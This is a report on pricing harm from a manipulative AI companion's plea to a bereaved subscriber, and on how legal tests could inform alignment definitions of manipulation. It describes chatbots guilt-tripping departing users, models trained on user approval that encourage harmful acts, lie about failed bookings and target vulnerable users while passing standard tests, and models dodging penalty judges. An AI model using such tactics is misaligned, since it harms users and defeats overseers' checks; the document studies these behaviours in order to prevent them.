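Willingness to accept is least reliable for the people these cases are about. Suppose a new subscriber to an AI companion would give it up for 10 dollars a month. After a year of conversations that the company designed to be hard to leave, she wants 200. She wants more because she now expects to miss it badly, not because it has become twenty times as good. If a court treated 200 dollars as the value of the service, the company would get credit for the dependence it had caused, and the more successfully a company manipulated its users, the more valuable its product would appear.

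The same distortion affects surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that regular chatbot users had a median price 36.90 dollars higher than infrequent users, but acknowledge that they did not account for digital addiction. Users also misjudge their future behaviour. In the phone experiment, the control group repeatedly underestimated their future use of the apps by about 4 per cent, even though Allcott and colleagues had just reminded them of their recent use.

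However, a high price does not prove dependence, because someone who needs a chatbot for her job may also sensibly demand a large sum to give it up. To tell the difference, researchers could ask for the user's price again after a break from the chatbot. If it has fallen sharply, part of the original price probably reflected habit. They could also ask what she would pay for a tool that helps her stop, since people who are happy with their use have little reason to buy one.

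Experiments with breaks reveal least about the people with the strongest claims, though, because the most dependent users would probably refuse to quit for the money offered. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Two weeks after the trial, they were still less lonely and reported a stronger sense of autonomy. But everyone in the trial had agreed to quit for 40 dollars a week, just as everyone in the Facebook experiment had accepted less than 102 dollars a month.

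### Pricing a fall in life satisfaction

Wellbeing valuation starts from a standard survey question, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", rather than asking people to name a price. People answer on a scale from 0 to 10. One point on that scale, for one person for one year, is a wellbeing-year, or WELLBY.

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) recommends valuing a wellbeing-year at £13,000 (range £10,000 to £16,000) in 2019 prices. Civil servants use it to compare public projects. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the lower end is meant to match the value the government already puts on a year of good health, and the upper end comes from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. A briefing on the work of LSE researcher Isaac Parkes gives an updated figure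 of £15,920 in 2024 prices.

The calculation has three steps. First, estimate how far the person's life satisfaction fell. Second, multiply by the fraction of a year for which it stayed down. Third, multiply by the value of a wellbeing-year. If Maria's satisfaction fell by 0.3 points for eight months, the result is:

0.3 × (8 ÷ 12) × £15,920 = £3,184, or about 3,660 euros.

The weak point is the assumed fall of 0.3 points in life satisfaction. HM Treasury describes a study for a water company which estimated that water flooding inside a customer's home lowered life satisfaction by 0.27 points. A fall of 0.3 would mean that the plea was about as bad for Maria as a flooded house. That is possible for a grieving woman but unlikely for most subscribers. With a fall of 0.03 points, the sum is about 366 euros.

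Research on chatbots does not support a large figure either. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in overall wellbeing, and Kirk and colleagues found none after a month with a warm companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) gives some reason to expect more harm over a longer period. It followed users of Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship with lower wellbeing. But this was a correlation, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

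The method would also miss the harm to dependent users who feel content, because it would count any rise in their life satisfaction as a benefit from the company.

### Maria's harm at twelve prices

| Method | Calculation | Result in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of fees | 8 months × €20 | 160 |
| German award for loss of control over data | Sum suggested by the BGH | About 100 |
| English award for misuse of data | £750, as in *Halliday* | 863 |
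| Vento lower band | £1,300 to £12,600 | 1,495 to 14,490 |
| Daily rate | 240 days × an assumed €5 | 1,200 |
| Statutory damages | $1,000 for one plea, or for each of eight | 850 to 6,800 |
| Conventional award | £15,000, as in *Rees* | 17,250 |
| Fee for permission | 5 to 50 per cent of an assumed €120 profit | 6 to 60 |
| Disgorgement | 8 months × (€20 − an assumed €5 in costs) | 120 |
| Survey price of data privacy | 8 months × $5 (to keep it) or $80 (to give it up) | 34 or 544 |
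| Loss from overuse | 240 days at $4.62 per 21 days, or 6.25 times that | 45 or 280 |
| Wellbeing-years | 0.03 to 0.3 points × 8/12 × £15,920 | 366 to 3,662 |

The highest figure is almost 3,000 times the lowest. Some of this spread comes from uncertain assumptions, such as the size of the fall in life satisfaction, but most of it comes from the methods measuring different things. The low figures mostly measure what the company gained or what Maria paid, and a 20-euro subscription limits both. The Vento bands come from a case about a person's career, and *Rees* concerned an unwanted pregnancy. The wellbeing figure is high because the Treasury values life satisfaction at close to what the government would spend to protect someone's health. Courts have never awarded damages for ordinary distress at that rate.

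A court could give Maria both a refund and an award for distress, because the refund covers her money and the award covers her feelings. It could not add a sum based on wellbeing-years to the award for distress, because that would count her unhappiness twice.

The most defensible total is the refund plus the sum awarded in a data protection case, because such cases involve similar conduct and distress. That gives her about 260 euros using the German figure and about 1,020 euros using the English one. A much higher total would need proof of more serious harm, or a reason other than compensation.

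### What happens with a million users

If the company sends the same plea to a million subscribers and each loses as much as the lower estimate of Maria's loss, the total harm is 260 million euros and the company's profit is 120 million.

Few victims would claim. In 2019, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied class action settlements in which people had to apply for their money, and found that a weighted average of only 4 per cent did. If 4 per cent of the subscribers claimed 260 euros each, the company would pay 10.4 million euros and keep more than 90 per cent of its profit.

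In 1998, the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out the standard formula for deterring a wrongdoer who often escapes liability: damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that the wrongdoer has to pay. Here that gives 260 ÷ 0.04, or 6,500 euros for each person who claims. About 3,000 euros each would be enough to wipe out the company's profit. Neither figure measures how Maria felt, so neither makes sense as compensation. The CJEU has ruled out increasing damages for deterrence under the GDPR, but American courts can sometimes do so through punitive damages.

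A multiplied award is also dangerous if the estimate of how many people will claim is wrong. If all million subscribers claimed 6,500 euros, the company would owe 6.5 billion, 25 times the harm. Illinois had a similar problem with its biometric privacy law, which set damages of 1,000 or 5,000 dollars per violation. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a restaurant chain broke the law every time an employee scanned a fingerprint. The company estimated that it could owe more than 17 billion dollars to about 9,500 employees, or nearly 1.8 million each. Legislators amended the law the next year so that each person could recover only once.

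English courts have been wary of large totals made from small uniform sums. Richard Lloyd's suggestion of 750 pounds for each iPhone user would have cost Google about 3 billion pounds, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case. Panopticon's *Representation of the people* (2021) explains that one person may represent all the others to establish that a company broke the law, but damages then require individual claims or a group action. Solicitors Journal's *Lloyd v Google [2021] UKSC 50* adds that Lloyd's claim, as presented, would not have met the minimum threshold for damages even if the law had allowed a fee for the use of people's data.

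The two-stage procedure is fair to the company, which pays only people who prove their harm, but it is hard to finance. The first stage is expensive and produces no money, and in the second, proving one person's distress may cost more than the compensation for it. A claim for 100 euros will not go ahead if a lawyer needs three hours to document it.

Insurance can help companies pay compensation, but manipulation is hard to insure. Suppose each of a million users has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 1,000 euros. The expected cost is 1 million euros. If the claims are independent, as with ordinary car accidents, the actual cost will be close to that every year, and an insurer can charge accordingly. If the claims all depend on whether one design was unlawful, the insurer will probably pay nothing, but it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of owing 1 billion euros.

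Standard American liability policies also tend to cover bodily injury but not distress alone, and they exclude harm the company intended. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Where cover is available, it weakens deterrence unless the insurer charges more for risky designs. For example, an insurer could offer a lower premium to a company whose chatbot simply confirms cancellations.

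Companies may argue that heavy liability would put a valuable product at risk. Nguyen estimates in *What is generative AI worth?* that American users gain 183 billion dollars a year from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. Dependence inflates that figure by an unknown amount, but even if the figure is right, it doesn't support the companies' argument, because subscribers would get nearly all the same benefits from a chatbot that let them leave. The court should therefore base the award on the manipulative practice rather than on the whole product.

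Compensation therefore justifies paying Maria a few hundred euros, and prevention justifies making the company pay far more than the total compensation due to the few people who sue. The only good reason to give those people the difference is that a larger award encourages them to sue. A regulator could instead take the company's whole profit of 120 million euros from its accounts, without having to assess how ashamed each of a million people felt. It would also have to add a fine, because if regulators catch only half of the companies that use such pleas and take only their profits, the pleas remain profitable on average.

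## What do the legal tests imply for defining manipulation in alignment work?

Fines and damages come only after a company has manipulated people, but developers can also try to prevent their models from manipulating users. This is part of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and it requires defining manipulation in a way that researchers can measure. The legal tests suggest that the definition should not depend on secrecy or on proof of what the model intended, and that developers should test replies on vulnerable users as well as average ones. The tests are a worse guide to how much manipulation a developer should tolerate, because courts set their thresholds partly to keep lawsuits manageable.

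### How researchers define manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It mainly covers systems that learn to manipulate people without any designer wanting it.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward, the score it learns to raise during training. Researchers can look for incentives by diagramming the causes and effects that lead from the system's actions to its reward. If a path runs through a user's feelings, the system has an incentive to change them. Maria's company creates such a path if it rewards its chatbot for keeping subscribers, because the plea makes her feel guilty and the guilt keeps her subscribed. The chatbot may still never learn to plead, for example because it never tries a plea during training.

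Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how to reach its objective. This does not require the system to be conscious, and they stress that its intent does not excuse the designers. One proposed test is to change what the system's actions achieve and see whether it adapts. If a chatbot's pleas stopped persuading users to stay and it switched to flattery, its attempts to keep them would look planned.

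Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. Covertness is hard to measure, because users may misunderstand how a system works, and asking whether it influenced them may encourage them to say yes.

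Harm raises a different difficulty. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. To apply it, a researcher has to decide what would have happened without the system and which changes in a person are bad. Some changes are not bad, since a news app that never changed anyone's beliefs would be useless. Because each of the four features causes similar problems, Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a single definition of manipulation.

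Deception is easier to define formally. According to *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), a system S deceives a person T about a statement φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

Roughly, S intends an outcome if S would not mind acting differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, a weak army in a war game deceives its enemy without lying. It stands its ground, and the enemy wrongly concludes that the army is strong and does not attack. If the enemy were certain to stay away, the army could just as well retreat, so it stood its ground in order to prevent the attack.

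In Maria's case, φ is "the chatbot will suffer if I leave". A developer could test for intention by simulating cancellations in which the subscription ends whatever the chatbot writes. If the chatbot pleads only when a plea could make a difference, it probably pleads to keep the subscriber. The third condition also covers a system that has no belief about φ either way, much as the tort of deceit covers recklessness.

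### Measuring the attempt and the result

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong of influencing someone in a way that undermines their ability to reason. Outcome harm is the damage done if the manipulation succeeds and the new belief or behaviour is bad for the person. On this view, every manipulative message causes process harm, even if the user ignores it.

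The Google DeepMind team measured both in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, then either discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side. Some talked to a version of the model instructed to use manipulative techniques, and others to a version that had a hidden goal but no such instructions. Afterwards the researchers asked participants to act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

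To measure process harm, another AI model checked the replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model writing them was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was not. Appeals to guilt were among the most common cues.

However, more cues often made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in the direction the model was pushing, while attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt mostly on people who were already resisting. Still, the results show that a developer cannot estimate the damage by counting cues.

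The outcome figures compare the model with a set of cards, so they also include people who changed their minds because the model gave them good reasons. The results varied by country and subject, with the strongest effects in finance and the weakest in health. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship, so we can infer little from their figures about how a plea would affect Maria.

### The laboratories' thresholds

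Google already tests new models for manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it was adding harmful manipulation to its safety framework, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered it two months later. The current threshold, in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), applies to a model that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains an assessment against this threshold and a section on external testing. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also lists persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of serious risk.

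Google's threshold would not cover Maria's case because it concerns people who misuse a model to cause large-scale harm. Google describes the threshold as exploratory. It is higher than most of the legal tests, which can apply to a case involving one customer and 160 euros, so a developer of companion chatbots would need a much lower threshold of its own. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also says that the framework relies on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

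### Manipulation that nobody designed

A chatbot can learn to manipulate users because they reward it for doing so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn approval, like a thumbs-up, from users played by other AI models. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user would approve. It also learned to say that a failed flight booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors.

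The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users susceptible. The chatbot learned to recognise them from information about their character, encouraged their harmful behaviour, and treated almost everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the chatbot's harmful behaviour.

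The users were simulated, and developers have since moved on to much stronger models. But Williams and colleagues argue that better training methods would make such manipulation more effective, because imperfect feedback causes it. Real users give imperfect feedback too. In more recent experiments by Cheng and colleagues, they rated flattering replies more highly.

### Intent

Researchers ask whether the system intended to influence someone, whereas courts ask about the company. Courts may infer the company's intention from what it designed and knew, or they may not require intention at all, as in English harassment law and EU consumer law. Carroll and colleagues describe the same split in financial regulation, where market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in Britain. They also cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who notes that American courts treat intent as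 important evidence of deceptive trading even where the law does not require it.

Carroll and colleagues have a good reason for considering intent, since without it a reply that a system tried once at random would count as manipulation. The law has a simpler test for accidents, which is whether the company knew or should have known about a practice and let it continue. A developer could use the same test. If testers find that a chatbot pleads with departing users, and the next version still does it, the pleading is no longer an accident, whatever is happening inside the model.

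Intent remains useful for choosing a remedy. A chatbot that pleads because it is imitating characters in novels will probably stop after some corrective training, but one that pleads in order to keep its users may switch to another tactic. Researchers should therefore try to measure intent, but they should not have to prove it before calling a reply manipulative.

### Covertness

Deceit requires a false belief, but many other legal tests cover open pressure. The California teacher in *Odorizzi* knew that his superiors wanted him to resign. A company can commit an aggressive practice by putting obstacles in a customer's way, even if the customer sees what it is doing.

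Krook finds that definitions of manipulation in medicine, politics and law all involve deception or trickery. Undue influence is a counterexample, and so is Maria's case, because the reminder of her bereavement was true. Carroll and colleagues would call the plea coercion if Maria recognised it as an attempt to keep her and did not assent to it. That is an odd description of a message to someone who could still cancel, and a developer who followed their account might leave undisguised pleas out of a test for manipulation.

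It is better to record covertness separately. Maria might also have understood the plea without knowing that the company had trained the chatbot to keep her from leaving, so one reply can be partly open and partly hidden. Recording covertness separately helps a developer choose a remedy, because a notice can reveal hidden influence but does little for a user who already knows why the chatbot is pleading.

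### Harm

Process harm resembles battery and outcome harm resembles negligence, because only negligence requires proof of damage. None of the established torts lets a person sue for manipulation without proving damage, although the proposed AI LEAD Act would come close by counting a highly offensive distortion of behaviour as harm.

EU consumer law combines process and outcome tests in a way that developers could copy. A regulator can stop a practice that is likely to change an average consumer's decision, even if nobody has complained, but a consumer who wants compensation must prove her own loss. Before release, a developer does not know whom a chatbot will harm, so it should act on the replies themselves and their likely effect. After release, the developer can see who stayed and for how long, and use these outcomes to decide which problems are most urgent and which customers should get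 refunds.

The AI Act's ban applies only where significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely. Researchers cannot use that standard directly in experiments because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, causing participants serious harm would be unethical. They measure small changes instead, partly because small harms to many people can add up.

### Average and vulnerable users

Most tests report an average over all participants, which can hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible, and a chatbot manipulates only them, in half of their conversations. If everyone uses it equally, only 1 per cent of conversations are manipulative. If a developer tests it on 100 randomly chosen users, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of them is susceptible.

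Some American legal tests refer to a reasonable person, and EU consumer law normally refers to an average consumer. But in a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, conduct can become outrageous because the defendant knew the victim was vulnerable. Carroll and colleagues report Willis's argument that a reasonable-person test no longer works when a company tailors its message to one individual at a particular time of day.

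The rule about known vulnerability is the best model for companion chatbots, because they learn so much about their users. A developer could simulate two users who are identical except that one has mentioned a bereavement, and have both try to cancel. If the chatbot pleads only with the bereaved user, or pleads harder with her, it is probably exploiting what she confided. The developer should then report the result for that group separately instead of averaging it with the results for other users. The known-vulnerability rule also doesn't treat every adult as fragile, since it requires special care only when the system has information about a weakness.

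### Consent

People can consent to influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a recommendation system to steer them towards learning more mathematics. Deciding which consent counts is harder, and lawyers have more experience with that than AI researchers. Daaka's signature on the operating table did not count as informed consent. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and as easy to withdraw as to give. Under the doctrine of undue influence, someone who pressures a person into agreeing cannot use that agreement to justify the pressure.

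Suppose Maria had told her chatbot in January that she gives up on things too quickly, and had asked it to argue with her if she ever tried to cancel. When she tries to cancel in June, the chatbot reminds her of this and asks whether she has changed her mind. That is acceptable because she asked for it. If she repeats that she wants to leave, she has withdrawn her consent and the chatbot should stop. Her request would never have covered the chatbot falsely claiming that it will suffer. Accepting the terms of service would not count as consent to any of this.

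A developer can also test for this by having simulated users give permission and later withdraw it in different words, then counting how often the chatbot carries on.

### Three replies to Maria

Three possible replies to Maria's attempt to cancel show how far the definitions differ.

- **Plea:** "I will suffer if you go. You know what it is to lose someone."
- **Delay:** "You told me our talks help you sleep. Why not decide after the weekend?" This is true, but the company has rewarded the chatbot for keeping subscribers, and the chatbot has learned that people who put off cancelling rarely try again.
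- **Wrong date:** "Your contract runs until December, so you can't cancel yet." The chatbot has misread the billing record. It makes such mistakes in the customer's favour just as often, and nobody at the company knows about them.

The table applies four tests: a strict research definition that requires all four features from Carroll and colleagues, the list of cues used by Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's ban on misleading and aggressive practices, and the tort of deceit.

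| Reply | All four features | List of cues | EU consumer law | Deceit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plea | Only if she did not see what it was for | Yes: appeal to guilt | Probably: aggressive | Possible, if she believed the chatbot would suffer |
| Delay | Yes, if she ends up paying for longer than she wanted | No | Probably not: too little pressure | No: nothing false |
| Wrong date | No: neither incentive nor intent | Probably not | Yes: misleading | No: nobody knew it was false |

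The plea is the easiest of the three to prevent because developers can recognise it by its wording. They can train the chatbot never to mention its own suffering or the user's losses when a user cancels, and can test this with thousands of simulated users.

Checking the wording would not reliably find the delay, because a caring friend might write the same sentence, so the developer has to look at the sentence's effects. It could randomly give some users the suggestion and others a plain confirmation, and compare how many in each group are still paying three months later. It could then tell those who stayed why the chatbot made the suggestion, and ask whether they were glad of it. Carroll and colleagues propose similar questions about how people want to use a system in future and whether they approve of a change afterwards. Answers from dependent users are less reliable, because their dependence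 may be why they approve.

The wrong date is a problem of accuracy. The developer should connect the chatbot to the billing system, check that its statements match, and check whether its mistakes tend to favour the company. If 90 out of 100 mistakes do, the chatbot has probably learned that such mistakes are rewarded, and the reply begins to look like manipulation.

These cases suggest a working definition. A reply is manipulative if:

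1. it makes a user more likely to change or postpone a decision than a plain answer would;
2. it does so by a means she would object to if she knew how and why the system had produced it; and
3. the system's training or instructions rewarded that effect.

This definition covers the plea, whether or not Maria saw through it, and the delay, for users who would object to it. It leaves out the wrong date, as long as the mistakes are random, and an honest offer of a cheaper plan. The second condition is the hardest to measure because it depends on what people would think if they were better informed. But researchers can at least ask them, which is easier than establishing what a language model intends.

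### Damages as a penalty in training

Legal damages vary with the harm, so they could supplement a definition that only sorts replies into manipulative or not. A developer might estimate what a court would award for each reply and subtract that sum from the model's reward. Training could then penalise exploiting a bereavement much more than writing "You're leaving already?" No published experiment seems to have tried this.

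The result would depend on whether the developer subtracted the harm or the expected legal bill. Suppose the plea raises the share of users who stay from 20 to 50 per cent, and each user who stays brings in 120 euros of profit. The plea earns an average of 36 euros (0.3 × 120) each time the chatbot uses it. If 4 per cent of the users it keeps would claim 260 euros each, the expected bill is about 3 euros (0.3 × 0.04 × 260), and the chatbot still learns to plead. If the developer subtracts the harm to every user the plea keeps, including those who would never claim, the penalty is 78 euros (0.3 × 260), which is more than the plea earns.

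Even the larger penalty puts a price on manipulation instead of forbidding it, so pleading with a wealthier subscriber would be profitable again if she were worth 500 euros to the company. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter argued that lawmakers should set a price when they can measure the harm but do not know how people ought to behave, and should forbid conduct when they know what is right but cannot measure the harm well. Cancellations fit the second case, because the right reply is obvious but estimates of Maria's harm run from a few euros to more than 17,000. A developer should therefore prohibit the plea. Graded penalties make more sense for matters such as how warm a chatbot should be, where nobody knows the ideal amount.

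### Objections to borrowing from the law

One objection is that legal thresholds partly reflect the cost of litigation. The worries about trivial claims and unlimited liability in *Metro-North v. Buckley*, the asbestos case, do not apply to a developer, who can correct a chatbot's reply without a trial. Falling short of "extreme and outrageous" is therefore no reason to leave a plea in a product.

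Other legal limits exist for reasons that also apply to training. Courts leave room for ordinary persuasion and let adults make choices that others think foolish. A chatbot penalised in training for every appeal to guilt might stop telling a suicidal user that her family would miss her. Developers should keep the limits that protect useful conversations and users' freedom, and ignore those that mainly limit courts' workload.

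Damages also understate harms that are difficult to prove. An English court would award nothing in negligence for a lost choice alone, and a dependent user who feels content may have no distress to show. A training penalty copied from court awards would therefore not discourage a chatbot from causing these harms. A developer could instead adapt the idea of a conventional award and subtract a fixed amount from the chatbot's reward whenever it improperly reverses a user's decision, as long as that amount is larger than the reward it gains by doing so.

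The most serious objection is that a model could learn to avoid only the harm that somebody can prove. Williams and colleagues saw something like this when they used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

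A penalty based on damages would be especially prone to this problem, because an AI judge would have to estimate the award from a transcript. The chatbot could reduce its penalty by avoiding users who write that they are upset, or by influencing users in ways that leave no trace in the text. Developers can make this harder by keeping some tests out of training, so the model never learns to pass them. They can also measure what users do, as in the test for the delay, instead of relying on what the chatbot wrote.

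The better solution is to remove the incentive. If the company stops rewarding its chatbot for keeping people who have asked to leave, pleading with them earns the chatbot no reward, whether or not anyone could prove the harm. The company could also handle cancellations on an ordinary web page, where the model can't reply. Removing the incentive is much harder when a user never tries to leave, like the widower who talks to his companion for four hours every evening. The company can stop rewarding long conversations, but if it still trains the chatbot on his approval, the chatbot may learn to make him dependent anyway.
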